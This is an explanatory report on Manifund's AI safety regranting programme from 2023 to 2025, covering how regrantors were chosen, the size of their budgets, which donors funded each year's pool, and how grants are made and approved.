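# Manifund's AI safety regrantors, 2023 to 2025: who was chosen, how much they could give and who paid

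## What a Manifund regrantor is and which records show who held a budget

Manifund is a small American charity that makes grants, most of them for AI safety, or work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It gives out much of its money through regranting, in which a donor's money is split into budgets and each budget goes to one person, a regrantor, who picks projects alone instead of persuading a committee. Manifund wrote in its fundraising post *Regranting in 2026* that it had run the programme every year since 2023. Its public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, showed a running total of $5.1 million in July 2026.

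Manifund's registered name is Manifold for Charity. The makers of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events, set it up in 2022 so that users could turn their play money into donations, according to Manifund's review of 2023. The charity began using the name Manifund in January 2023, when it launched a website for impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project that pay out if the project later wins a prize. Regranting became its main business in May. The team was two people, one of whom still spent about 30% of his time on Manifold, according to Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* from that year.

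A regrantor's budget is the most they can direct to others. The money normally comes from someone else, although in 2026 Manifund wanted regrantors who work at AI companies to pay for part of their own budgets. The donor gives to Manifold for Charity, and the regrantor recommends how the charity should spend the money. Ordinary donors on the site can also contribute to proposals that applicants have posted, but only a regrantor can write up a proposal on someone else's behalf, according to Manifold for Charity. This lets a regrantor offer a grant to a researcher who never thought of applying.

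### From donor to bank account

One of the first grants began in mid-2023, when Jesse Hoogland posted a proposal on Manifund's site for six months of work on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Manifund had expected most grants to start with a private conversation between regrantor and recipient, but anyone could post a project and wait for a regrantor to take an interest.

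Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had mentored Hoogland and knew others on the team, gave $100,000. Rachel Weinberg, who built Manifund's website and also held a budget, had offered to add 10% to whatever other regrantors gave, and Manifund reported at the time that Hubinger accepted her offer. Weinberg, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch also contributed, bringing the total to $143,000. Hubinger's budget came from an anonymous donor (donor D), while Manifund funded the other three budgets itself, mainly from a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant.

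Hubinger then had to give his reasons publicly, because Manifund posts the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's reasons for every grant. Hoogland's group became Timaeus, a research organisation. Manifund later argued that the early public comments from Hubinger and Kidd had probably helped Timaeus raise more money from SFF.

After a regrantor recommends a grant, the grantee signs an agreement to use the money only for charitable purposes. Manifund checks that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission, and can refuse it. If Manifund approves the grant, the money goes to the grantee's account on its site, and the grantee withdraws it. At the 2023 launch, Manifund expected everything after the first conversation to take less than two weeks. By 2025, it advertised that an urgent grant could reach the grantee's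 bank account less than a week after the recommendation.

### What Manifund will and won't pay for

Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason. In an early version of its rules, it promised to "strongly defer" to regrantors' judgement, but by March 2025 it expected only to "often defer". It is hard to say how much that change of wording matters in practice. Manifund's review of 2023 describes two refusals, both made because regrantors had rushed to spend at the end of the year and recommended more than the pool could cover. Manifund would otherwise have approved both grants.

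Regrantors can direct money to registered charities, individuals and, after due diligence, companies. A grant to a company may be an investment. Austin Chen, a founder of both Manifold and Manifund, and Isaak Freeman invested $40,000 from their budgets in Lantern Bioworks, a startup working on a bacterium that prevents tooth decay. Manifund explained in *Why self-fund your regranting* (2026) that its general policy is to return any proceeds from such an investment to the regrantor's account.

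Manifund has no official restriction on causes, so regrantors can fund work on tooth decay. Most regrantors care mainly about AI, but the dashboard also lists $5,000 towards widening eligibility for organ donation and $20,000 for a YouTube channel about progress studies.

Regrantors may fund projects they advise or are otherwise involved in. Manifund holds those grants to a stricter standard, and under the newer rules it generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries. Some regrantors go further than the rules require. In 2023, Joel Becker found a biosecurity project he thought worth funding but had a conflict of interest with the recipient, so he passed it to another regrantor, Gavriel Kleinwaks, who funded it.

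Manifund's published rules on politics are vaguer than the grant agreement. The early version of the rules ruled out donations to political campaigns. The later one says that Manifund does not "generally" permit donations to campaigns or lobbying, which could suggest that exceptions exist for both. The grant agreement forbids the grantee to take part in any campaign for or against a candidate. It also forbids attempts to influence legislation, but Manifold for Charity drops that clause in rare cases and keeps its overall spending within the "expenditure test", the limit that US tax law puts on lobbying by charities. A regrantor who works on policy can therefore fund research and public reports without trouble, but can seldom fund lobbying.

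All the 2023 regrantors were volunteers at launch. Manifund had considered paying them but couldn't decide whether to do it per grant, per hour or by commission, so it planned to revisit the question later. In 2025 it wanted regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants, and it didn't mention a fee in its announcement.

### The Future Fund precedent

Manifund took the model from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund announced its scheme in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* in February 2022, with 21 regrantors and budgets that would expire after six months. By April it had more than 100 regrantors. In the *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead and colleagues put budgets at $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts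 of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants.

Beckstead and colleagues were more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. They wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the grants, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as their open call for applications. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by then.

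Manifund's launch post put the Future Fund's regranting at about $100 million over six months, which is probably too high. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, but by mid-June they had used about $31 million. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) that regrantors had promised a little over $50 million by 1 September. To reach $100 million, they would have had to promise nearly as much again in September, the last month of the trial.

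The Future Fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Manifund's founders knew regranting as recipients, since an offer from a Future Fund regrantor had started Manifold Markets' first investment round. The June update lists the $1 million that followed among its examples. Manifund's own program was far smaller, with about $2 million to give away in its first round. It was also open to any donor, whereas the Future Fund's regrantors had spent one foundation's money. Donors without time to learn the field could add to the budget of a regrantor they trusted.

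The other big difference was publicity. The Future Fund listed many of its regrants but did not plan to name its regrantors. Manifund published nearly everything, and readers of the launch post objected on behalf of grantees. One said that a grant for medical expenses, for example, should be private. Another noted that grantees with unusual names are much easier to find through a search engine. Manifund guessed there was perhaps a 30% chance that it would change the policy within a year, but it did not. It told people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders, so the public record covers only grants that both sides were willing to make public.

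### Finding out who held a budget

The regrantors for a given year are somewhat hard to list because Manifund has published several counts that disagree, even though every grant has names attached.

| Record | Number of regrantors | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund, 2023 launch post | 14 | People with budgets on the day of the launch |
| Manifund, review of 2023 | 16 | 5 large and 11 small regrantors |
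| Manifund, 2025 launch post | 10 | The "first" regrantors for 2025 |
| Manifund, 2026 fundraising post | 13 | The pool that gave away $2 million in 2025 |
| Manifund, dashboard, 2025 cycle | 14 | People with at least one grant in the cycle |
| Manifund, dashboard, all years | 22 | "Total regrantors" |

Launch posts are the best evidence of whom Manifund meant to fund, but they go out of date within weeks. Kidd joined in the first month of the 2023 programme, and Becker, Renan Araujo and Nuño Sempere also joined after the launch. Qualy the Lightbulb, a pseudonymous regrantor, withdrew in that first month for personal reasons. The 14 regrantors at launch plus these four, minus Qualy, make 17, but only 16 appear in the review, so at least one other person had probably left. Manifund mentioned further withdrawals but did not name anyone.

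In 2023 Manifund offered some applicants a budget and others only a listing on the site as regrantors, so that users could donate to them. A profile marked "regrantor" therefore doesn't prove that Manifund gave the person a budget.

The dashboard shows only people who made grants, so it misses regrantors who had a budget but didn't spend it. Lisa Thiergart, Tamay Besiroglu and Aidan O'Gara were all on the 2025 launch list but made no grants in the 2025 cycle. Sempere and Freeman, both regrantors from 2023, appear in that cycle with $100 each. Those amounts look like the last of old balances, so the two men probably don't belong in the 2025 cohort. Excluding them leaves 12 people, which still doesn't match Manifund's count of 13.

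A grant's date doesn't always show which year's budget it came from. The 2025 cycle ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, so a grant made in June 2026 counts as 2025 money. Dan Hendrycks, one of the large regrantors of 2023, made a $190,000 grant that Manifund dates to January 2024, just after regrantors had rushed to use up their 2023 budgets. That grant alone doesn't show that he had a new budget for 2024.

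The lifetime figure of 22 regrantors can't include everyone who ever held a budget. The review lists 16 people for 2023. Nine of the ten announced for 2025 don't appear as regrantors in Manifund's accounts of 2023, and neither do Ethan Perez and Alexandra Bates, who made grants in early 2026. Adding these 11 would make 27. Most likely 22 is the number of people who have made at least one grant. The dashboard lists each payment separately, so its 331 grants to 201 projects are a count of payments. For example, Becker gave Lyptus Research, a safety group in Sydney, $150,000 in two payments, which count as two grants.

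The 2024 names are harder to check because there are far fewer other records. The main source is the 2024 tab on Manifund's regranting page, which also has tabs for 2023 and 2025. Later posts confirm a few of the names. Manifund wrote in *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) that Becker had taken part every year, and it has elsewhere credited Neel Nanda with an $8,000 regrant for a review of AI safety research in 2024. Most of the people in the 2026 post are people Manifund hoped to recruit, so being named there does not show that someone was a regrantor.

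The dashboard allows a rough estimate of how much regrantors gave. In 2023 they gave about $1.9 million, which is the year's $2.01 million in grants minus $95,000 from unaffiliated donors. They gave another $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle. That leaves about $1.2 million of the $5.1 million total for 2024 and the first three months of 2025.

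## Raising the money: the donors behind each year's pool

Most of the money Manifund's regrantors have given away came from donors Manifund has never publicly named. The best-documented year is 2023, when one anonymous person gave about four-fifths of the pool and SFF gave the rest.

| Year | Size of the pool | Who gave it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1.9 million | Donor D ($1.5 million) and SFF (about $400,000) | SFF's own grant list for its share, Manifund's word for D's |
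| 2024 | $1.5 million planned | Not publicly named | A plan in one of Manifund's funding applications |
| 2025 | $2.25 million by the launch | Several donors, not publicly named | Manifund's launch post and a draft of it |
| 2026 | $2 million to $5 million sought | Open appeal, partly to AI company staff | Manifund's fundraising posts |

### 2023: donor D and SFF

In May 2023, while Manifund was waiting for the projects in its first impact certificate round to finish, it was introduced to D, who liked the Future Fund's regranting scheme and wanted to fund regrantors of their own. D offered $1.5 million for the year. Manifund had not planned to run a regranting programme, but it already had a website, a registered charity and a way of paying people, so it could start quickly.

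D picked the large regrantors and then seems to have mostly left them alone. When a reader of the launch post suggested a chat channel for each regrantor and their donors, Manifund guessed that D had neither the time nor the interest, and considered sending weekly updates instead. D does seem to have had AI safety in mind, since one regrantor wrote under the same post that work on it was "sort of what the donor wanted".

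D reviewed the grants in September and thought them somewhat better than expected. According to Manifund, D was open to renewing the programme for 2024, "pending other considerations", which Manifund didn't specify.

About $100,000 of D's gift is hard to trace. Manifund's review of the year puts the large regrantors' pool at $1.4 million and doesn't explain the difference. Running costs are the most likely explanation. According to *Ways to give*, Manifund's web page for donors, it can keep up to 5% of a general donation to regranting. Keeping 5% of $1.5 million would take $75,000 and leave $1.425 million, which rounds to the review's figure. But Manifund hasn't published its terms with D, so this is a guess.

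Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) paid for most of the small regrantors' budgets. Manifund wanted a larger group than D's five people, one that would discuss more and fund a wider range of projects. Unlike D's gift, this money appears in the funder's own records. *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $1,241,000 for "General Support of Manifold Markets", with Manifold for Charity as the receiving charity. In that round SFF advised two funders: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Six recommenders estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and an algorithm turned their estimates into suggested grants. The announcement doesn't show which funder paid for which grant.

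Manifold for Charity said its own share was about $400,000, a third of its latest SFF grant, with no restrictions on its use. That grant is almost certainly the one for $1,241,000, a third of which is about $414,000. SFF did not mention regranting in its entry for the grant. Its recommenders backed Manifold in general, and Manifund chose to spend the money on regrantors.

The two donations total $1.9 million, which Manifund probably rounded up to "~$2 million" at the launch. In the launch post, Manifund credited D and "smaller grants" from other funders, but SFF is the only other funder it has identified as a source of regranting money.

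### The FTX money

Manifund held a third large donation in 2023, $500,000 from the FTX Future Fund for charity prediction markets, the original scheme for donating play money. By then, billions of dollars belonging to FTX's customers were missing, and someone emailed to ask whether FTX money funded the regranting budgets.

Manifold for Charity answered that it intended to pay for regrants from D's and SFF's donations. It had spent only about $120,000 of the Future Fund grant, and the rest was "in a bit of limbo" while the prediction market programme continued. It hoped to avoid the ethical questions, which it called "somewhat thorny", by raising money elsewhere, but it wouldn't rule out using the grant for something else. There is no sign that Manifund did so in 2023, since D's and SFF's donations are enough to account for both groups of regrantors. By the end of the year it had capped the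 charity programme at $10,000 a month, a rate at which the unspent $380,000 would have lasted about three years.

The $1 million that the Future Fund put into Manifold Markets was separate. It went to the company, not the charity, and Alameda, the trading firm tied to FTX, received shares in return.

Manifund also earned some money from two loans of $300,000, one to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and one to AltX, the trading firm of the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch. It reported a "nice return" on both but did not say which donations it had lent out.

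### Pitches that failed

Manifund wanted to grow much faster, and later in 2023 it asked Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, for $5 million in unrestricted money. Manifund was aiming for a budget of $10 million over the next year and planned to seek the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Ventures, the startup investor Y Combinator, and individuals.

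The $5 million would have paid for more regrantors, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Manifund's waiting list was growing by about one strong applicant a week. Manifund also wanted to raise the budgets of regrantors who did well and hire a full-time grantmaker to assess grants and regrantors. Part of the money might have gone to impact certificates instead, including a yearly AI safety prize of more than $1 million.

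Open Philanthropy turned down Manifund's application. Manifund hasn't published the reasons, but the application had an obvious weak point. Manifund had raised about $2.4 million since it started and had committed only about $0.8 million of that, yet it was asking for twice the total it had raised.

Manifund also pitched regranting, without success, to "Lightspeed", probably Lightspeed Grants, a fast funding round that Lightcone Infrastructure ran that year. Y Combinator rejected Manifund's pitch for impact certificates.

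Small donors were more willing to give. Seven new ones joined in the week after the launch, and by the end of the year about 40 people had given $95,000 to projects on the site. The largest single donation was $25,000 from Dylan Mavrides to Joseph Bloom, an independent AI safety researcher. Manifund had expected good regrants to persuade people to add to regrantors' budgets, but "very little" of the individual money went there. Manifund never gave an exact figure. Its list of the ten biggest individual donors adds up to about $101,000, so a few thousand dollars must have gone to something other than projects, perhaps to regrantors or impact certificates.

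Manifund didn't explain why people skipped the regrantors, but its website may be part of the reason. Someone who browses grant proposals and reads the comments is already doing the work that a regrantor would do for them. *Ways to give* advises against regranting for donors who have strong views about which projects are best and want to spend their own time evaluating them. The donors who most needed regrantors were too busy to be on the site. Manifund hoped to find them among technology founders and quantitative traders, but admitted that it hadn't seriously tried. It called fundraising the main constraint on the regrantor programme.

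### 2024: a pool without a named donor

The best evidence about the next pool is *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, Manifund's early 2024 application for running costs. In it, Manifund reported that it had run one regranting round for $1.9 million and would launch a second in April for $1.5 million, mainly for regrantors with expertise in AI safety. Manifund didn't name a donor.

That was a plan, and Manifund's plans at the time were ambitious. In the same application, Manifund set a goal of moving $10 million to $100 million in 2024, far more than all its regrantors had given by mid-2026. The 2024 pool may well have been below $1.5 million. Regrantors gave only about $1.2 million in 2024 and early 2025, and subtracting the other periods from Manifund's figure of $5.2 million for its whole regranting budget to date leaves about the same amount.

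Donor D is the obvious candidate. D was open to renewing, and the planned amount was exactly what D had given the year before. D's chosen people also kept their budgets, or got new ones. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review of past grants by a Manifund employee, discusses three large ones:

- $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to the research organisation Epoch AI, for a new benchmark
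- $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a platform for writing about AI safety, which became AI Frontiers
- $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management, in February 2025

All three men were large regrantors in 2023. Manifund has said that the large regrantors' entire 2023 pool went to projects, so at least the February 2025 grant probably needed new money. It would make sense for D to keep funding people D had picked, but another donor could just as easily have liked the same list, and $1.5 million is a round enough number that the match could be a coincidence.

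Open Philanthropy looks less likely to have been the 2024 donor. Richardson reports that Gleave supported SaferAI partly because SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money. If Open Philanthropy had funded Gleave's budget, the grant would have been a strange way around that problem. This isn't conclusive, since some organisations can accept a funder's money through an intermediary but not directly. Manifund has not publicly named the donor, and the evidence is too weak to identify one.

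### 2025: $2.25 million and what donors got for it

Manifund had raised $2.25 million "so far" when it announced its first regrantors for 2025. In the draft of that announcement, Manifund wrote that the money came "from donors", so there was more than one, but it named none of them in either version. How much each gave is also unknown, and one large donor could again have provided most of the money.

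Manifund told regrantors that its donors weren't keen to pay for things Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway, because their gift would then in effect save Open Philanthropy money. That would be an odd worry if Open Philanthropy were the main donor. Austin Chen wrote in a note within Richardson's review that when Manifund and its donors consider running the programme again, they look for grants to projects that wouldn't otherwise have had the money. He compared the ideal regrant to an early investment in an undervalued startup. A donor who looked strictly for such grants might not have renewed after seeing the three grants above, which Richardson had picked out as poor fits for regranting.

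In 2025, donors could fund the programme as a whole and let Manifund divide the money, add to a particular regrantor's budget, or nominate a new regrantor, much as D had done in 2023. At the 2023 launch, Manifund had invited people who wanted to direct at least $100,000 that year to designate their own regrantors. By early 2025 it had lowered the threshold, offering to work with anyone giving a substantial amount, "eg $50k+", to nominate people who shared their values.

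None of these routes gives the donor a say over individual grants. *Ways to give* rules out a donor veto, on the grounds that the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without improving the grants much. Donors can read the published reasons for each grant and, if they dislike a regrantor's choices, give to someone else next time.

Manifund had in mind a donor who was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. This donor would give $50,000 or more a year and worry about AI safety, but wouldn't know the field well or want to spend much time learning it. Manifund described the service as a part-time programme officer. It argued that good programme officers for AI safety are hard to hire because anyone who knows enough to do the job could be doing safety research instead, whereas a regrantor can keep their day job.

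Even at $50,000 each, a large gift for an individual, it would take 45 donors to raise $2.25 million. Such donors seem hard to find, since only two individuals gave Manifund $20,000 or more in 2023.

### The 5% contribution

In 2025 Manifund also asked large donors for an extra 5% towards its running costs, and in return promised to work closely with them on what they wanted their giving to achieve. Under the older terms in *Ways to give*, the 5% comes out of the donation, so as little as $47,500 of a $50,000 gift could go to regranting. Under the 2025 terms, the donor would pay $52,500 and the full $50,000 would go to regrantors.

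The fee may explain why the dashboard gives the 2025 budget as $2.1 million when Manifund had raised $2.25 million. If the $2.25 million included the fee, about $2.14 million would have been left for grants. Manifund hasn't confirmed this, and it could have raised more after the launch.

Manifund could have raised money for its running costs separately. *Ways to give* argues that a fee is better because it tests whether donors think the service is worth its price, and that Manifund should stop if they don't. The principle is reasonable, but the fee is too small to be a proper test. A 5% fee on $2.25 million brings in about $112,000, and in early 2024 Manifund was looking for $500,000 to support four or five full-time staff and larger experiments. Regranting would have to reach $10 million a year for the fee to bring in that much. Until then, donors to regranting pay well below the cost of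 running an organisation that size, and Manifund has to find the rest elsewhere.

### The 2026 appeal

For 2026 Manifund asked for at least $2 million, enough to repeat the previous year with 10 to 15 regrantors starting at $100,000 each. Its target was $5 million, which would fund 15 proven regrantors at $200,000 each and 20 more at $50,000 each. Those starting budgets add up to $4 million, presumably leaving $1 million for top-ups and costs. Manifund again asked donors to contribute 5% to its own budget.

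To persuade donors, Manifund relied mainly on the example of Timaeus, a research group to which its regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023. The group had merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculated that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget to date.

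This shows that one early grant can matter a lot, but it probably gives the regrantors too much credit. Richardson, writing for Manifund a year earlier, thought that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway and that the grant mainly let it start several months sooner. Manifund also chose its best example after seeing how every grant turned out, and nobody actually receives the $7.6 million.

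More generally, Manifund claimed that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few opportunities that others have missed. It also expected Anthropic and OpenAI staff to give a lot of money to AI safety soon, faster than foundations could hire people to spend it.

Those staff were potential donors as well as potential regrantors. Many of Manifund's best regrantors had worked at AI companies, and Manifund wrote that they had judgement but no ready cash "until now". It had already tested having regrantors pay part of their own budgets, in a microgrants programme run by the AI researcher Leo Gao. The older sources of money looked less promising. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had made the small regrantors possible in 2023, lists no grant to Manifund in its 2026 round.

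### Regrantors who bring their own money

Manifund also invited people with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 to join as entirely self-funded regrantors. This arrangement lacks the central feature of regranting, which is that the donor delegates the decision to someone else. Manifund mostly provides these donors with its usual administration, including fiscal sponsorship, where the gift passes through Manifund's charity if the recipient doesn't have one.

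Manifund is useful to people who keep their donations in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Most of these funds pay only established charities, so they can't easily cover an independent researcher's living costs or a career change. Self-funded regrantors can also use Manifund to invest in companies or lend to them. Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF, an AI safety fund, arranged investments of $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, as well as a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch. None of the three appears among the 2025 grants on Manifund's dashboard, so the total of $1.15 million was apparently separate from that year's pool.

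## Choosing the regrantors

After promising the money in 2023, D picked the five large regrantors. Manifund's staff picked the first small ones, then added at least four more from an open application. There is no public account of how Manifund chose regrantors for 2024. By 2025, it was inviting people using criteria it had published.

| Route | Who decided | Who came in that way |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination by a donor | D | The five large regrantors of 2023 |
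| Choice by staff | Manifund | The nine small regrantors at the 2023 launch |
| Open application | Manifund | Ryan Kidd, Renan Araujo, Joel Becker and Nuño Sempere in 2023 |
| Invitation against published criteria | Manifund | Tamay Besiroglu and probably the rest of the first ten in 2025 |

### D's five and the staff's nine

Manifund told a reader of the launch post that the donor had chosen the regrantors with $400,000 and that its own team had chosen those with $50,000. The donor's five were Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume of Anthropic, Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR AI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded the investment firm Situational Awareness. Gleave had helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker for work on existential risk, until 2022.

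When donors nominate regrantors, they get people whose judgement they already trust, and the charity can't easily be accused of favouritism. But a donor from outside the field may choose well-known people with little spare time. Manifund thought that D's picks had great judgement but were very busy, and that $400,000 was too little to get such people to spend much time looking for projects. In its review of the year, it rated the large regrantors' programme 7 out of 10 and the small regrantors' programme 8. However, Manifund was rating its own work, and it had chosen the small regrantors itself.

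For the small budgets, Manifund wanted people who shared its values and put a high priority on preventing global catastrophes. People with varied backgrounds could meet these broad criteria. Marcus Abramovitch ran a crypto fund and used to play poker, Isaak Freeman was studying mathematics at Berkeley, and Gavriel Kleinwaks worked on biosecurity. The staff also chose an anonymous regrantor called Qualy the Lightbulb. One reader had taken the name for a joke, and another asked how an anonymous regrantor fitted with Manifund's promise of transparency.

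Manifund didn't publish its reasons for each of these choices. One regrantor guessed in the comments that they were chosen for their forecasting on Manifold Markets, which is plausible, since the staff could look up anyone's record on their own site.

Choosing people this way was quick, but it meant the staff mostly chose from people they had some connection to. A reader defended this as normal for a new project and thought the only real alternative was a blinded application process, which would have its own drawbacks. Manifund conceded that its first group was heavily American and centred on the San Francisco Bay Area.

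### The open application

Manifund took applications to find people its staff would have missed. It received 15 in the first week after the launch, took on two of the applicants and shortlisted four more.

The two were Renan Araujo and Joel Becker. Araujo was helping to start new projects at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and knew people across Southeast Asia, India and South America. Manifund expected him to hear about opportunities that other grantmakers would miss. Becker had run several projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and had many contacts in it. He had also made more profit than any other forecaster on Manifold Markets, so the people reading his application already knew of him.

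Ryan Kidd joined later that month. He helped run MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, so he regularly met promising people. Manifund approved Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, the same year.

Manifund put several other strong applicants on a waiting list because it had no money for them. They included experts in preparing for catastrophes, European AI policy and campaigning for a moratorium on AI development. Manifund advertised these specialities to donors in its newsletter, hoping that someone would fund a regranting budget. It doesn't seem to have found anyone that year, since the review still describes many promising candidates as waitlisted.

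This limits how far the open application can widen the group. It can find people with unusual expertise, but they can use that expertise only if they get funding. Manifund has still kept the route open, with an "Apply here!" link on its general page about regranting and another in the 2025 announcement.

### Betting on people without a record

Many funders of risky projects practise "hits-based giving". They accept that most grants will achieve little, because a few great successes can make up for the rest. In 2023 Manifund applied this idea to people and called it "hits-based delegating". It gave budgets to a wide variety of regrantors, many with little or no record of making grants. It planned its budgets expecting some regrantors to do nothing, and some did go quiet or withdraw.

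There were two arguments for giving beginners small budgets. The first was that they could learn by making real decisions in public, and future donors could look at the results before trusting them with more. The second was that the money would make more of a difference. Manifund said that it might favour people without much grantmaking experience, since senior grantmakers could probably find money for a good project elsewhere. A $50,000 budget would matter more to someone who had never been able to fund anything.

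Becker is Manifund's favourite example. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he listed eight grants from his first half-year, totalling $51,000. He gave $17,550 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, and $7,200 to Robert Long for research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Both later attracted much larger funders. In 2025 Becker joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and co-wrote some of its most discussed work. Manifund presents this as a sign that regranting also develops the regrantors.

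Becker came with an outstanding forecasting record and a wide network, so he might have done well without a budget. He is also only one of eleven people. A fairer test would follow all the small regrantors and compare them with the applicants Manifund turned away, but nobody has published one.

Manifund had become less sure of the idea by 2025. In that year's announcement, it said it still mostly avoided inviting existing grantmakers, but added that grantmaking may improve with practice, so experienced grantmakers might achieve more with the same money. This is in tension with the 2023 argument, because if practice matters a lot, a beginner's first grants will be worse than an expert's, and the extra opportunities the beginner finds have to compensate for that.

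### The missing account of 2024

Manifund doesn't seem to have announced its 2024 regrantors the way it did those of 2023 and 2025, so how it chose them has to be inferred from a few names.

Most of the known regrantors in the second round were returning ones: Becker, and probably Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Gleave, who kept making large grants. Renewing its existing regrantors would have been the easiest way for Manifund to fill a second round.

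Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, was a new regrantor. His transaction list on Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page begins with a $250,000 deposit in 2024, followed by a grant for open-source research tools. By October, Manifund was calling him a regrantor in *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*, without saying how he had become one.

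A donor could have nominated him, an option Manifund still offered in March 2025. His first deposit was also five times the usual budget for regrantors that staff picked in 2023, which suggests that a donor chose him. But Manifund could just as well have invited him directly and given him a larger budget because of his position. In 2024, Manifund most likely renewed several existing regrantors and added at least one by a route it hasn't disclosed.

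### The 2025 criteria

Manifund published its criteria for choosing regrantors when it announced the first ten for 2025. It called the choice of who gets a budget the most important decision that it and its donors make. Donors could still nominate people and anyone could apply, but Manifund wrote the criteria as a guide to whom it would invite. It invited at least one of the ten, Tamay Besiroglu, according to an editor's note in Richardson's review of past grants.

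Manifund wanted regrantors with taste, meaning people who had been "early and right" about projects and people. It compared this skill to hiring and to angel investing, in which an individual puts money into a company before most investors have noticed it. It drew on both to advise funding people rather than projects.

The only test for taste that Manifund offered was a good track record, which is hard to get without money to give away. One way around this is to look at what people have built. At least four of the first ten were former grantees. Besiroglu, Lisa Thiergart and Marius Hobbhahn had been involved in projects that earlier regrantors funded, and Gavin Leech received a regrant from Nanda and Kidd in 2024 for a review of AI safety research.

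Manifund saw this as a strength. It likened budgets to a reward for past good work, which gives successful people more say over what happens next. The practice can also produce a rather closed circle of people who fund each other and then choose projects together. In 2025, Leech held a budget alongside both regrantors who had funded him the year before. In 2023, Becker gave $8,000 to a project of Sempere's, who was also a regrantor that year. None of this is improper, and Manifund publishes the grants, but someone talented whom nobody in the circle knows will find it harder to show good taste.

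Regrantors needed time to look for grants, not just to approve whatever turned up. Manifund hoped they would give five hours a month. It also preferred people whose daily work already brought them leads, and gave managers, rather than researchers, as an example.

The results give that preference some support. Kidd, who by then ran MATS, made about a quarter of the 146 grants that Manifund lists for the 2025 cycle, most of them small. But three of the first ten regrantors, Besiroglu, Thiergart and Aidan O'Gara, made none at all. They may have had reasons other than a lack of time. Still, if the time criterion was meant to exclude people who wouldn't use their budgets, it didn't exclude these three.

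Chen didn't want to rule out busy people. In a note in Richardson's review, he argued that they are usually busy because they are competent and well connected. Famous regrantors also make it easier for Manifund to raise money and to be taken seriously. This reason for picking someone has nothing to do with the quality of their grants, and Chen added that Manifund shouldn't give it too much weight.

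Manifund wanted regrantors who would notice different things. It listed the backgrounds it wanted across the group, including places (the Bay Area, Washington, London and China), subjects such as AI policy and field-building, and kinds of organisation, from think tanks to startups. It also wanted people from competing AI companies. Because this criterion applied to the group as a whole, a strong candidate could lose out if Manifund already had someone similar.

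Manifund had followed the same reasoning when it appointed Araujo in 2023, though it hadn't yet written it down. Of the first ten regrantors for 2025, only Nanda was listed as working at any of the three companies Manifund named (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). Ethan Perez of Anthropic was making grants by February 2026.

Manifund mostly didn't invite people who were already grantmakers or who could recommend projects to wealthy donors. It thought a budget would make less difference in their hands, since they might spend it on something another funder would have paid for.

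D hadn't followed any such rule in 2023. Gleave had recently been managing a fund, and Hendrycks ran an established organisation. Manifund itself made an exception in 2025.

### Aidan O'Gara's unused place

O'Gara worked at Longview, which makes grants on behalf of large donors, and so had about as much access to other funding as anyone in the field. Manifund explained why it was still excited to have O'Gara as a regrantor.

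With a Manifund budget, O'Gara could fund projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly, and could also make smaller grants. Longview rarely considered grants under $200,000, while Manifund wanted regrantors to start early projects with $5,000 to $50,000 and could pay within days. O'Gara would presumably come across many small projects at work and have no way to fund them. On this reasoning, the test for choosing a regrantor is whether they can already make the particular grants that regranting is good for, and a professional grantmaker at a large fund may well be unable to.

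It was a sensible argument, but it never got a test, because O'Gara made no grants.

Manifund hasn't said why O'Gara made no grants. O'Gara may have turned down the budget after the announcement, found nothing suitable to fund, been too busy with a full-time grantmaking job, or had a conflict with Longview's own work. The job may not be the reason, since Thiergart and Besiroglu also made no grants and neither was a professional grantmaker.

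In 2026 Manifund wrote that it was excited to invite grantmakers from Longview, Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic, another funder, "this time around". It gave the same reason as it had for O'Gara, that professionals find grants that are too small, too strange or too far off topic for their employers. O'Gara, the exception in 2025, had not made a single grant. Inviting professionals was now closer to a policy, though Manifund still leaned towards people with fewer other ways to give.

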